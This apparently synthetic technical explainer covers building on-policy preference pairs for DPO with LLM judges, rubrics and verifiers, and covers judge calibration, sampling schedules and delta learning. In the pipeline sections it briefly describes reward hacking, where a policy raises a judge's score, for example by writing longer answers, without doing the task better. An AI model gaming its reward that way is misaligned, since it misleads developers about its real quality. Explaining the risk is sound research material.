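# Building on-policy preference data with LLM judges, rubrics and verifiers, and calibrating the judge

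## What the method is and what it trains

On-policy preference data are pairs of answers written by the model being trained, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. Developers use these pairs late in training, after the model has learned to follow instructions, to make good answers more likely and poor ones less likely. People used to supply the labels. In the automated version that is now common, a second language model scores each answer against written criteria, small programs check whatever code can verify, and a script turns the scores into pairs.

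*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) shows how two answers to the same prompt are scored. In the prompt, a user asks for a college with open enrolment and regional accreditation, forbids the words "DuPage" and "Dade", and requires at least fifteen uses of the letter p. A first model reads the prompt, without the answers, and writes five criteria. Four are hard rules worth one point each: the answer must recommend a named college that fits, avoid the two forbidden words, use at least fifteen p's, and state nothing false about the college. The fifth is a graded score, worth slightly less than one point, for how well the text hangs together as a recommendation. A second model then judges each answer separately. Both answers fail the first rule because they ask about the user's preferences instead of naming a college. To count the p's, the judge runs a short program,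 which returns 16 for answer A and 13 for answer B. A scores 3.10 points in total and B scores 2.00. The prompt, with A labelled as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, becomes a training pair.

These two answers come from a benchmark. To train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu and Wang sampled eight answers to each prompt from the model itself, scored each answer twice, and rescaled the average scores to run from 0 to 1. They then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest if the gap exceeded 0.05. On that scale the college answers score about 0.62 and 0.40, so the pair would be kept. Answer A would be the "chosen" answer even though it doesn't recommend any college. "Chosen" only means better than the other answer in the pair, so a chosen answer can still be poor.

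### Terms

The model being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. A language model's actions are its answers to prompts. Each of the several answers sampled for a prompt is a *candidate*. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and the *margin* is the difference between their scores.

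An answer is *on-policy* if the policy itself, or a very recent copy of it, wrote it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a comparison of ways to select training pairs, uses the same definition. Answers from other models, people or old copies of the policy are *off-policy*. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, use a third term, "offline", for fixed data sets, but for preference pairs it is usually enough to call these off-policy too. On-policy data become stale as the policy changes. If a developer samples all the answers once and then trains on them for two passes, the data are on-policy at the first update and slightly stale at every later one.

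A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to score answers one at a time (pointwise judging) or to pick the better of two (pairwise judging). The *rubric* is the written list of criteria the judge applies, often with weights. A *verifier* is a check that uses evidence other than the judge's own reading of the answer, such as a reference answer, a unit test for code or a word count. The program that counted the p's is a verifier, even though the judge chose to run it.

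### Ranking accuracy and calibration

A judge can rank answers correctly even when its scores are inaccurate. *Ranking accuracy* is how often it scores the better of two answers higher, regardless of the exact scores. *Calibration* is how closely its scores match the fraction of answers that are correct. If a judge is calibrated, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 for correctness are correct. A judge that gives every correct answer 0.95 and every wrong answer 0.90 ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it assigns a 90% chance of being correct to answers that are always wrong. A judge that gives every answer 0.6, on a set where 60% are correct, is calibrated on that set, but its scores can't be used to rank the answers.

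In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a language model which of two answers was less harmful and used its probabilities for the two options as training labels. On a test of 438 comparisons, larger models chose better when they reasoned in writing first. But the written reasoning usually committed the model to one option before it gave its verdict, so the probabilities came out near 0 or 1, far more extreme than the model's accuracy justified. Models trained on those labels drifted towards extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore forced every such probability into the range from 40% to 60%, which preserved the ranking but removed most of the confidence. The clamped probabilities were still poorly calibrated, since a verdict that was nearly always right got a label of at most 60%, but they made the trained models' answers less extreme. Without the written reasoning,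 the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and using them directly worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

### From preferences to a loss

Training needs a rule that connects preferences between answers to the probabilities in the model. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden quality and that the better answer wins a comparison with a probability that depends on how far ahead it is:

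$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $\succ$ means "beats". The hidden quality $r(x,y)$ is called the reward. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing. A judge's rubric points need not lie on this scale. The college answers are 1.10 rubric points apart, which would mean a 75% chance of winning if those were Bradley–Terry points, but there is no reason to assume they are.

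Developers used to fit a separate reward model to preference labels and then train the policy by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. For any given reward, the policy that does best under the penalty has a known form: the starting model's probability for an answer, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry difference that term cancels, and what remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

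$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the policy's implicit reward, which measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since the start of training.

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ ("winner") is the chosen answer and $y_l$ ("loser") is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable weights $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The logarithms are natural. $\beta$ controls how far the policy can move from the reference model, with smaller values allowing more movement.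 Liu and Wang used 0.1.

This formula doesn't include the judge's scores, which were 3.10 for the "chosen" answer A and 2.00 for the "rejected" answer B. A pair with a wide margin therefore counts the same as one that barely passed the threshold. In plain DPO, the size of a score matters only earlier, in deciding which pairs to keep.

### One step of training

For a single pair, one step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

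$$\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

$\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in weight space that increases the quantity after it fastest. So the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the second lowers that of the rejected answer. But the loss falls only when the gap between the two grows, and since both answers share the same weights, a step can widen the gap while both probabilities fall.

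The factor in front sets how strongly each pair updates the policy. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and the factor $\sigma(0)$ is one half. If, after some training with $\beta$ at 0.1, the chosen answer is about seven times likelier than under the reference model and the rejected one about twenty times less likely, the implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the factor drops to 0.38. The factor shrinks for pairs that the policy's implied rewards already rank as labelled and grows for pairs they rank the other way. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

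The same factor makes wrong labels harmful. If the labels in the example just given are swapped, the push reverses direction and the factor rises from 0.38 to 0.62. The factor grows as the policy disagrees more with the label, even when the label is wrong, so a wrong label pushes harder the more firmly the policy had the order right. Liu and Wang's college prompt gives a real example. They gave the same two answers to an older pairwise judge, Rubric-ARM, whose rubric also required fifteen p's but which had no program to count them. It picked answer B, which has 13 p's, over the answer with 16 in all three repeats and in both orders of presentation, so asking it again would not have helped. A DPO step on that verdict would make answer B more likely at the expense of the other answer.

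Whether such errors ruin a data set depends on whether they are random or systematic. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO raises an answer's probability when the answer wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implied rewards predict, and lowers it when the answer wins fewer. If a judge flips one label in ten at random, an answer that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 82% of them in the data. This weakens the training signal but mostly preserves its direction. A judge that cannot count letters, however, makes the same mistake on the same kind of answer every time, and adding more pairs does not average it out.

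Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the answer never occurs in the comparisons. In a real network, this is true only of the direct effect of training, because all answers share weights and training on one also shifts the probabilities of similar ones. The result still explains much of the interest in sampling from the policy, since training then directly changes the probabilities of answers that the policy actually writes. Even a flawless judge does little to raise the probability of a good answer that resembles none of the candidates.

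Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, uses the same scores without forming pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO compares each answer's score with the mean and spread of the scores in its group of candidates, then makes answers above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. Liu and Wang's system and the one in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) both use a single pointwise score to pick the best and worst candidates for DPO and directly as the reward for GRPO.

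### How the labels moved from people to models

Before 2022, preference training typically required tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model label 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. For each harmlessness comparison, the judge model read a conversation, two possible answers and one of sixteen written principles, drawn at random. Both answers came from the model that reinforcement learning would start from, so the data were on-policy at the outset, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this would help. They used the labels to train a separate preference model, whose scores guided the reinforcement learning. DPO, published five months later, removed the need for a separate preference model.

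The current form of the pipeline dates to *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). *UltraFeedback* collected 63,967 instructions and had four models answer each one, picked at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then rated all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The judging already had several features of later methods: GPT-4 was given a written description of what each score meant, gave a reason with every score, and saw the four answers to an instruction side by side so that it would apply the same standard to each. The pool included strong and weak models from the same family so that writing style would not become a sign of quality.

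But nearly all of those answers are off-policy for a developer training some other model. Later pipelines kept the scoring but took the answers from the model being trained. The Japanese LLM-jp project, in its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), drew four answers per prompt. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, with a separate scale for safety prompts, and the project paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. This produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller of its two models. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also used four answers per prompt, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and collected no human preference labels because its developers could not afford any.

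### The order of work

First, the current policy writes several candidate responses to each prompt. A person or a model then writes the criteria, either once for the whole data set or separately for each prompt. The judge and the verifiers score the candidates, and a selection rule turns the scores into pairs. Each pair takes many runs of the judge. Liu and Wang used about 21,600 prompts, with eight candidates per prompt and two scorings per candidate, which works out to nearly 350,000 judge runs for some 20,400 pairs.

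Before training on the pairs, a careful developer checks the judge against an *audit set*, a sample of the policy's own answers with labels from a source the developer trusts more than the judge. The audit set shows how often the judge ranks answers correctly and how well it is calibrated, meaning whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The developer then trains the policy with DPO. The trained model can replace the old policy and write new candidates for another round, and in self-rewarding set-ups it also serves as the judge. Each round changes the answers the judge has to score, so an audit from the first round may no longer be valid in the third. A policy trained for long enough against one judge may also learn to raise its score without doing the task any better, which is known as *reward hacking*.

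## Sampling candidates from the current model

DPO directly changes the probabilities of only the answers in its pairs, so pairs written by other models can leave a policy's own faults uncorrected. If a policy often invents citations, a pair in which neither answer contains an invented citation does not directly discourage this. When the policy writes its own candidates, some will contain invented citations, and a competent judge can mark those as rejected.

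The policy also learns little from borrowed answers it would hardly ever write. *P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that read images, argues that DPO cannot teach a policy any answer its reference model would never produce, because the update for such a pair vanishes. The update doesn't vanish at the first step, when the policy equals the reference model and every pair's update is scaled by a factor of one half, but it nearly does later. Suppose a chosen answer starts out $10^{60}$ times less probable than the policy's usual answers. Once training has made it $10^{30}$ times likelier, its implicit reward with $\beta$ at 0.1 is 6.9. If the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed, the scaling factor is then about 0.001, so the pair has almost no further effect even though the policy still practically never writes the chosen answer.

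Answers sampled from the policy also become outdated as it trains. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the policy's text eventually looks nothing like the training pairs, and the loss keeps adjusting answers the policy no longer gives.

### How often to draw fresh answers

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed sampling new answers throughout training. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy writes two answers to a prompt at each iteration, a language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair before writing the next. The method uses the ordinary DPO loss, but the pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed data set. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that picking one answer over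 another provides little information, and that DPO and related methods were designed for fixed data. It uses a numerical reward from the AI annotator instead.

Sampling in rounds, with one batch of fresh answers per round, takes less compute. Sampling only a single batch takes the least, and that batch is often mixed with other models' answers.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked final answers to mathematics problems against a reference, and a reward model scored answers to real user prompts from the WildChat collection. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a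 judge model (here GPT-4) compares answers with those of a fixed opponent.

| Source of the training answers | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Starting model only | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | unstable |
| Refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Refreshed every 5 steps | not run | 78.7 |
| Refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
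| Refreshed every step, GRPO instead of DPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The starting model wrote the answers for the second row, so they were on-policy at the first update. Staleness alone therefore lowered scores by about five points in mathematics and about thirty in chat. In mathematics, a refresh every 100 steps was enough, and the differences among the refreshed runs are within the noise. The chat runs went through their only 1,000 prompts in 32 steps, and a 100-step interval made training unstable there. The chat gains may also include some reward hacking. The reward model was biased toward long answers, and the policy's answers grew longer during training, although Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

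If the answers are refreshed at every step, the policy cannot update until the judge has finished. With an interval of ten steps, the policy can answer ten steps' worth of prompts in parallel and the judge can score the answers together. This helps most when the judge is slow, for example because it reasons through a rubric and runs code. Generating the answers also takes a lot of computing power. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Reinforcement learning also needs fresh answers, and when the team used it to train the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generation took about five times as much computing power as the updates.

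### Prompts, number of candidates and temperature

A prompt yields a useful pair only if its candidates differ in quality. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped a mathematics problem whenever all its candidates were right or all were wrong, which removed roughly half of each batch. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, then $n$ independent candidates include at least one right and one wrong answer with probability

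$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, two candidates give a pair of one correct and one incorrect answer in 18% of cases, four in 34% and eight in 57%. If it solves the problem half the time, four candidates give such a pair in 88% of cases. Extra candidates therefore help most on very easy and very hard prompts, but a developer can save money by dropping those prompts instead. Before reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and removed prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time.

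With graded scores, sampling more candidates also improves the best one. If quality follows a bell curve and the judge ranks perfectly, the best of two candidates lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of sixteen 1.77. Each doubling adds a little less, and a judge that makes mistakes captures only part of the gain. Lanchantin and colleagues found no further benefit beyond eight candidates, though they tested this with GRPO. Four to eight candidates is a reasonable range.

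*Temperature* controls how random the sampling is. At 1.0, with no cut-off for unlikely words, the candidates follow the policy's own probabilities. Lower settings favour the most likely words, which makes candidates more alike and hides rare failures. Higher settings add variety, but much of it is text the policy would rarely produce in use. Lanchantin and colleagues trained at 1.0 with no cut-off and tested at 0.6. In their mathematics runs, the policy's word choices became much less varied during training, so a temperature that gives varied candidates at first may give near-copies later. They tried adding a reward for variety but could not keep it stable.

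The subject mix of the prompts matters as much as these settings. Training on chat prompts alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3%. The combined mix also beat chat-only training on Arena-Hard, a second chat benchmark, by 57.1 to 50.4. Adding prompts from a subject doesn't always improve scores in that subject. When Ettinger and colleagues added coding prompts to their mix, coding scores fell.

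### Tülu 3: one large mixed batch

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete recipe for the single-batch schedule, with all its data, in *Tülu 3*. They first selected prompts, including some they had already used for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier phase in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The next two stages followed UltraFeedback. Four models from a pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer on the same four aspects. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one.

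The reused prompts gave 96,911 off-policy pairs and 19,444 pairs labeled on-policy in the recipe. The policy wrote only one of the two answers in each on-policy pair, or about one in twelve of all the answers in this part of the data. Lambert and colleagues still found that including the policy's answers led to higher average benchmark performance than using a purely off-policy set built from the same prompts.

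Pan and colleagues later started from the same fine-tuned Tülu model and varied the on-policy share by mixing rejected answers written by the policy into off-policy data. With good chosen answers, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by two points. With poor chosen answers, the 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by only two points, so adding on-policy rejected answers didn't make up for the lack of good chosen ones.

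Lambert and colleagues also found that adding distinct prompts improved the results, while forming more pairs from the same prompts did not. When they expanded the data for 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, average performance stayed about the same, with slight losses on three benchmarks. Prompts that the model had not seen in fine-tuning worked slightly better than reused ones, and the best mix contained both. A developer with a fixed judging budget should therefore spend it on new prompts before drawing more pairs from old ones.

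Lambert and colleagues found that the choice of judge made surprisingly little difference. They had five models label the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained one policy on each set of labels. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, the policies scored 57.3 with GPT-4o as the judge, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. This result may not hold for candidates sampled from a single policy. UltraFeedback's answers come from models of very different strength, which makes many of the pairs easy to judge. Candidates from a single policy are closer in quality, so a weaker judge has more chances to get their order wrong.

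### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, built preference pairs without a judge. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and starting model, but took every chosen answer from a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and every rejected answer from the even smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised the policy's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data raised it to 63.0, and they estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for that data cost about $10,000. GPT-4o gave the chosen answers in their set an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in Tülu 3's. Geng and colleagues call the gap in quality between the two answers in a pair the *delta*, and argue that a policy can learn from it even when neither answer is better than what the policy already writes.

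A toy experiment isolates the effect. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average. Imitating answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4. When DPO trained the same model to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it produced 81.1. A theorem by Pan and colleagues helps to explain the overshoot. If chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

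$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of an answer among the chosen and the rejected ones. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the exponent is 10. An answer twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling. DPO therefore pushes the policy along the difference between the two sets and can carry it well past the chosen answers. Real training stops long before this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

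Geng and colleagues prove a related result for a simple classifier. Represent the perfect classifier by a unit vector $\theta^*$ and two imperfect teachers by unit vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$. Training a student to prefer the first teacher's labels to the second's moves it, on average, along $\theta_c - \theta_r$. The part of that movement that points towards the perfect classifier is

$$(\theta_c - \theta_r)\cdot\theta^* = \cos(\theta_c,\theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r,\theta^*)$$

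which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if both are worse than the student. Errors that the teachers share cancel in the subtraction. The remaining errors could still reinforce the student's own, but random errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten such pairs of teachers help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models trained on similar data may share more errors with the student than random teachers do, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

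Geng and colleagues built 21 preference data sets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. Results improved as the average quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 points, as scored by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two sets made the policy worse. In these, the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred to those of the 32-billion and 14-billion models. Both answers in each pair were much better than the policy's own, and training lowered the probability of both. In the best set, the size-based labels agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the set with GPT-4o gave a score of 62.9, no better than labelling by size.

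### Why Olmo 3 added weaker answers

Ettinger and colleagues turned to this method because imitating a stronger model had stopped improving theirs. Their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.3 after fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B, which itself scored 83.2, lowered the average to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with the same answers as chosen and answers from Qwen3 0.6B as rejected, raised it to 72.9. They also turned to this method because a Tülu-style pipeline needs a varied pool of models, and few open models that showed their reasoning were available.

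For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and added newer models to the pool that generates answers. The new data did no better than the old. They suspected that the models in the pool had become too uniformly good, leaving little contrast between chosen and rejected answers, so they made sure that weak models answered every prompt and used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one.

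| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Updated judge pipeline | 55.4 |
| With weak models added | 56.3 |
| With the worst answer as rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

The judge and the size rule did about equally well alone, and better together. But the case for combining the two sources is weaker than it looks from the average, because about two thirds of the final 2.8-point gain came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

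Pairing answers from two models also teaches every consistent difference between the models, including unwanted ones. Larger models write longer answers, so the pairs taught length along with quality. Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference in chat pairs to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also found that scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a competition mathematics test were still improving at that point.

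### How good the chosen answer must be

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. They collected five answers of graded quality for each prompt and trained on different combinations. With the worst answer always rejected, improving the chosen one from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best answer always chosen, varying the quality of the rejected one kept the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%. In a stricter test, they kept the chosen answers identical and nearly doubled the gap, which added 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the chosen answers at an almost constant gap added 8.7 points.

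This only partly conflicts with delta learning. Both studies find that once the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers is clear, making the rejected answer even worse helps little. They differ on whether better chosen answers keep helping, partly because their benchmarks differ. GSM8K scores rose by only about one point in the first of these experiments, while Geng and colleagues averaged over many tests of knowledge and reasoning. Chat quality seems to depend more on good examples.

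Pan and colleagues also show that fresh sampling achieves little when the chosen answers are fixed and the current policy writes only the rejected ones. Near the start of training, every pair has about the same factor, so the rejected side contributes the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. That average is zero because the probabilities of all answers sum to one. The remaining gradient is roughly that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In their experiments, the two methods scored similarly, at 37.6% and 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback prompts and at 19.0% and 18.7% with a smaller set. Fresh answers can have a larger effect when they can also be chosen.

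### When fresh answers are worth their cost

Whether a policy gains more from its own answers or from other models' answers depends on how good it already is. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained several models either on their own answers or on UltraFeedback's, with the same small ranking model labelling both. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 from its own answers and 3.1 from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. After that round on UltraFeedback's answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 from its own and 3.0 from more of UltraFeedback's. Phi-2, weaker still, got worse when it trained on its own answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak policy first needs varied answers that show it what good ones look like, and that a stronger policy gains more from high-quality answers,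 which it can by then write itself.

They turn this into a test that a developer can run before generating a full batch. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two answers from the policy with each of two from the alternative source. If the policy wins more than half of all the comparisons, the developer uses its answers; otherwise, the developer uses the other source's. Llama-3 won 62% of its comparisons and Phi-2 won 23%. Zephyr won 40% before its first round of training and 66% after training on UltraFeedback's answers. The test failed once, for a Zephyr model already trained on its own answers. That model won 58% of its comparisons but gained more from the other source.

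On-policy answers are therefore worth generating once the policy wins this comparison, especially when the goal is to remove the policy's own faults. Refreshing them about every ten steps then gives most of the benefit of continuous sampling. When the judge can barely separate the candidates, as happens when all the answers are strong, contrast between them matters more than whether they are on-policy. Adding a weaker model's answer then restores a signal, though it mostly teaches the policy to avoid the weaker model's faults. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling, its average score rose by only 0.4 points.

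Olmo 3 used both kinds of data, training first with DPO on contrasting pairs and then with reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers. In a single run of each variant, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 72.7 after DPO alone, 71.9 after reinforcement learning alone and 74.1 after both.

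## Writing the rubric

A judge marks only what the rubric lists, so the rubric largely decides which of the policy's answers become chosen ones. Liu and Wang give their rubric-writing model several worked examples. In one, a user wants exactly three paragraphs about a fictional detective named Jasper, all in lowercase, with "jasper" as the first word of the second paragraph. The complete rubric has five criteria:

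| Criterion | Type | Points | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three paragraphs | Hard rule | 1 | Program |
| Only lowercase letters | Hard rule | 1 | Program |
| Second paragraph begins with "jasper" | Hard rule | 1 | Program |
| About a fictional detective named Jasper | Hard rule | 1 | Reading |
| Reads as one coherent piece, not as filler that fits the format | Principle | 0 to 0.99 | Reading |

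As in the college example, hard rules are pass or fail. Liu and Wang call the graded criteria *principles*. However many principles a rubric has, together they are worth slightly less than one hard rule, so good style can't make up for a broken rule.

Other systems give each criterion its own weight. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use positive weights for qualities that an answer should have and negative weights for faults. The judge gives each criterion a grade $g_k$ of 1 or 0, and the score is

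$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. One of their rubrics, for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this and then wanders off into an irrelevant fact about acids gets full marks. If the rubric also had a criterion worth −3 for irrelevant detail, the same answer would score 6/9, or 0.67.

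### What makes a criterion checkable

A checkable criterion tests one thing, and two careful readers would reach the same verdict on it. "Uses a professional tone" isn't checkable because readers disagree about what is professional. Liu and Wang's prompt replaces it with an objective tone that avoids "I", "my" and exclamation marks. "Names a free outdoor location" should be two criteria, because neither a pass nor a fail is correct for an answer that names an expensive outdoor location.

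A criterion should also be no stricter than the user was. In another of Liu and Wang's examples, a user wants a prompt that will produce an argument for buying a Tesla, and adds that it could "maybe" dispel some common myths. The rubric has no criterion about myths, because an answer that doesn't address them can be just as good.

Developers disagree about whether a criterion should contain the correct answer. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) requires criteria to include every detail the judge will need, so that the judge doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. Liu and Wang forbid such details unless the user supplied them, because they turn one possible answer into a checklist. Including the answer makes sense when a question has a single correct answer that someone has checked, but for open requests it would penalise good alternatives.

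Liu and Wang's prompt sets five tests for keeping a criterion. The criterion must follow from the instruction or the type of task, and answers that differ in substance must be able to meet it. It must remain useful for unseen answers, capture a real success or failure, and not repeat another criterion. The resulting rubrics average 4.9 criteria, and 56% of all the criteria are hard rules.

### Experts and prompted models

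*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts can write rubrics without being influenced by particular answers. Two annotators read only the instruction and independently write two to ten yes/no questions. A senior reviewer merges the two lists, keeps the questions both annotators agree on, and removes overlaps and contradictions.

Zhang and colleagues did this for 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. They selected hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Seven judge models picked the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the experts' rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right on 38.8%, 57.8% and 84.9% of pairs respectively, and Gemini 3 Pro on 57.3%, 60.4% and 82.5%. Across the seven judges, the experts' rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 points. Generating more rubrics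 or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 58.0% of pairs with its own full rubric, but on 75.4% with only two expert criteria. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, where the worse answer less often looks better.

The models' rubrics often missed requirements that the user had left unstated. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The experts' rubric required an answer to acknowledge this and define which cases it covered. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and full coverage. It therefore passed an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything and failed one that stated its limits.

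Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the expert ones. *Recall* is the share of expert criteria that at least one generated criterion matches, and *precision* is the share of generated criteria that match an expert one. Five prompting methods had a recall of 26% to 54% and a precision of 24% to 46%. The method with the highest recall started from general criteria that people had written. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong, but many of them together can outweigh the criteria that matter.

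Liu and Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the instruction alone. They started from 41,388 pairs of answers with known preferences. For each pair, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read only the instruction, reasoned about what the user wanted and wrote a rubric. It then scored the two answers separately. Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 cases in which the preferred answer scored higher and trained the small model to imitate the reasoning and rubrics. They thus used the preference labels only to choose which rubrics to keep, not to write them. With a judge trained on the same cases, the system picked the preferred answer 68.1% of the time, averaged over eleven sets of test pairs, compared with 57.0% for the same small model before training.

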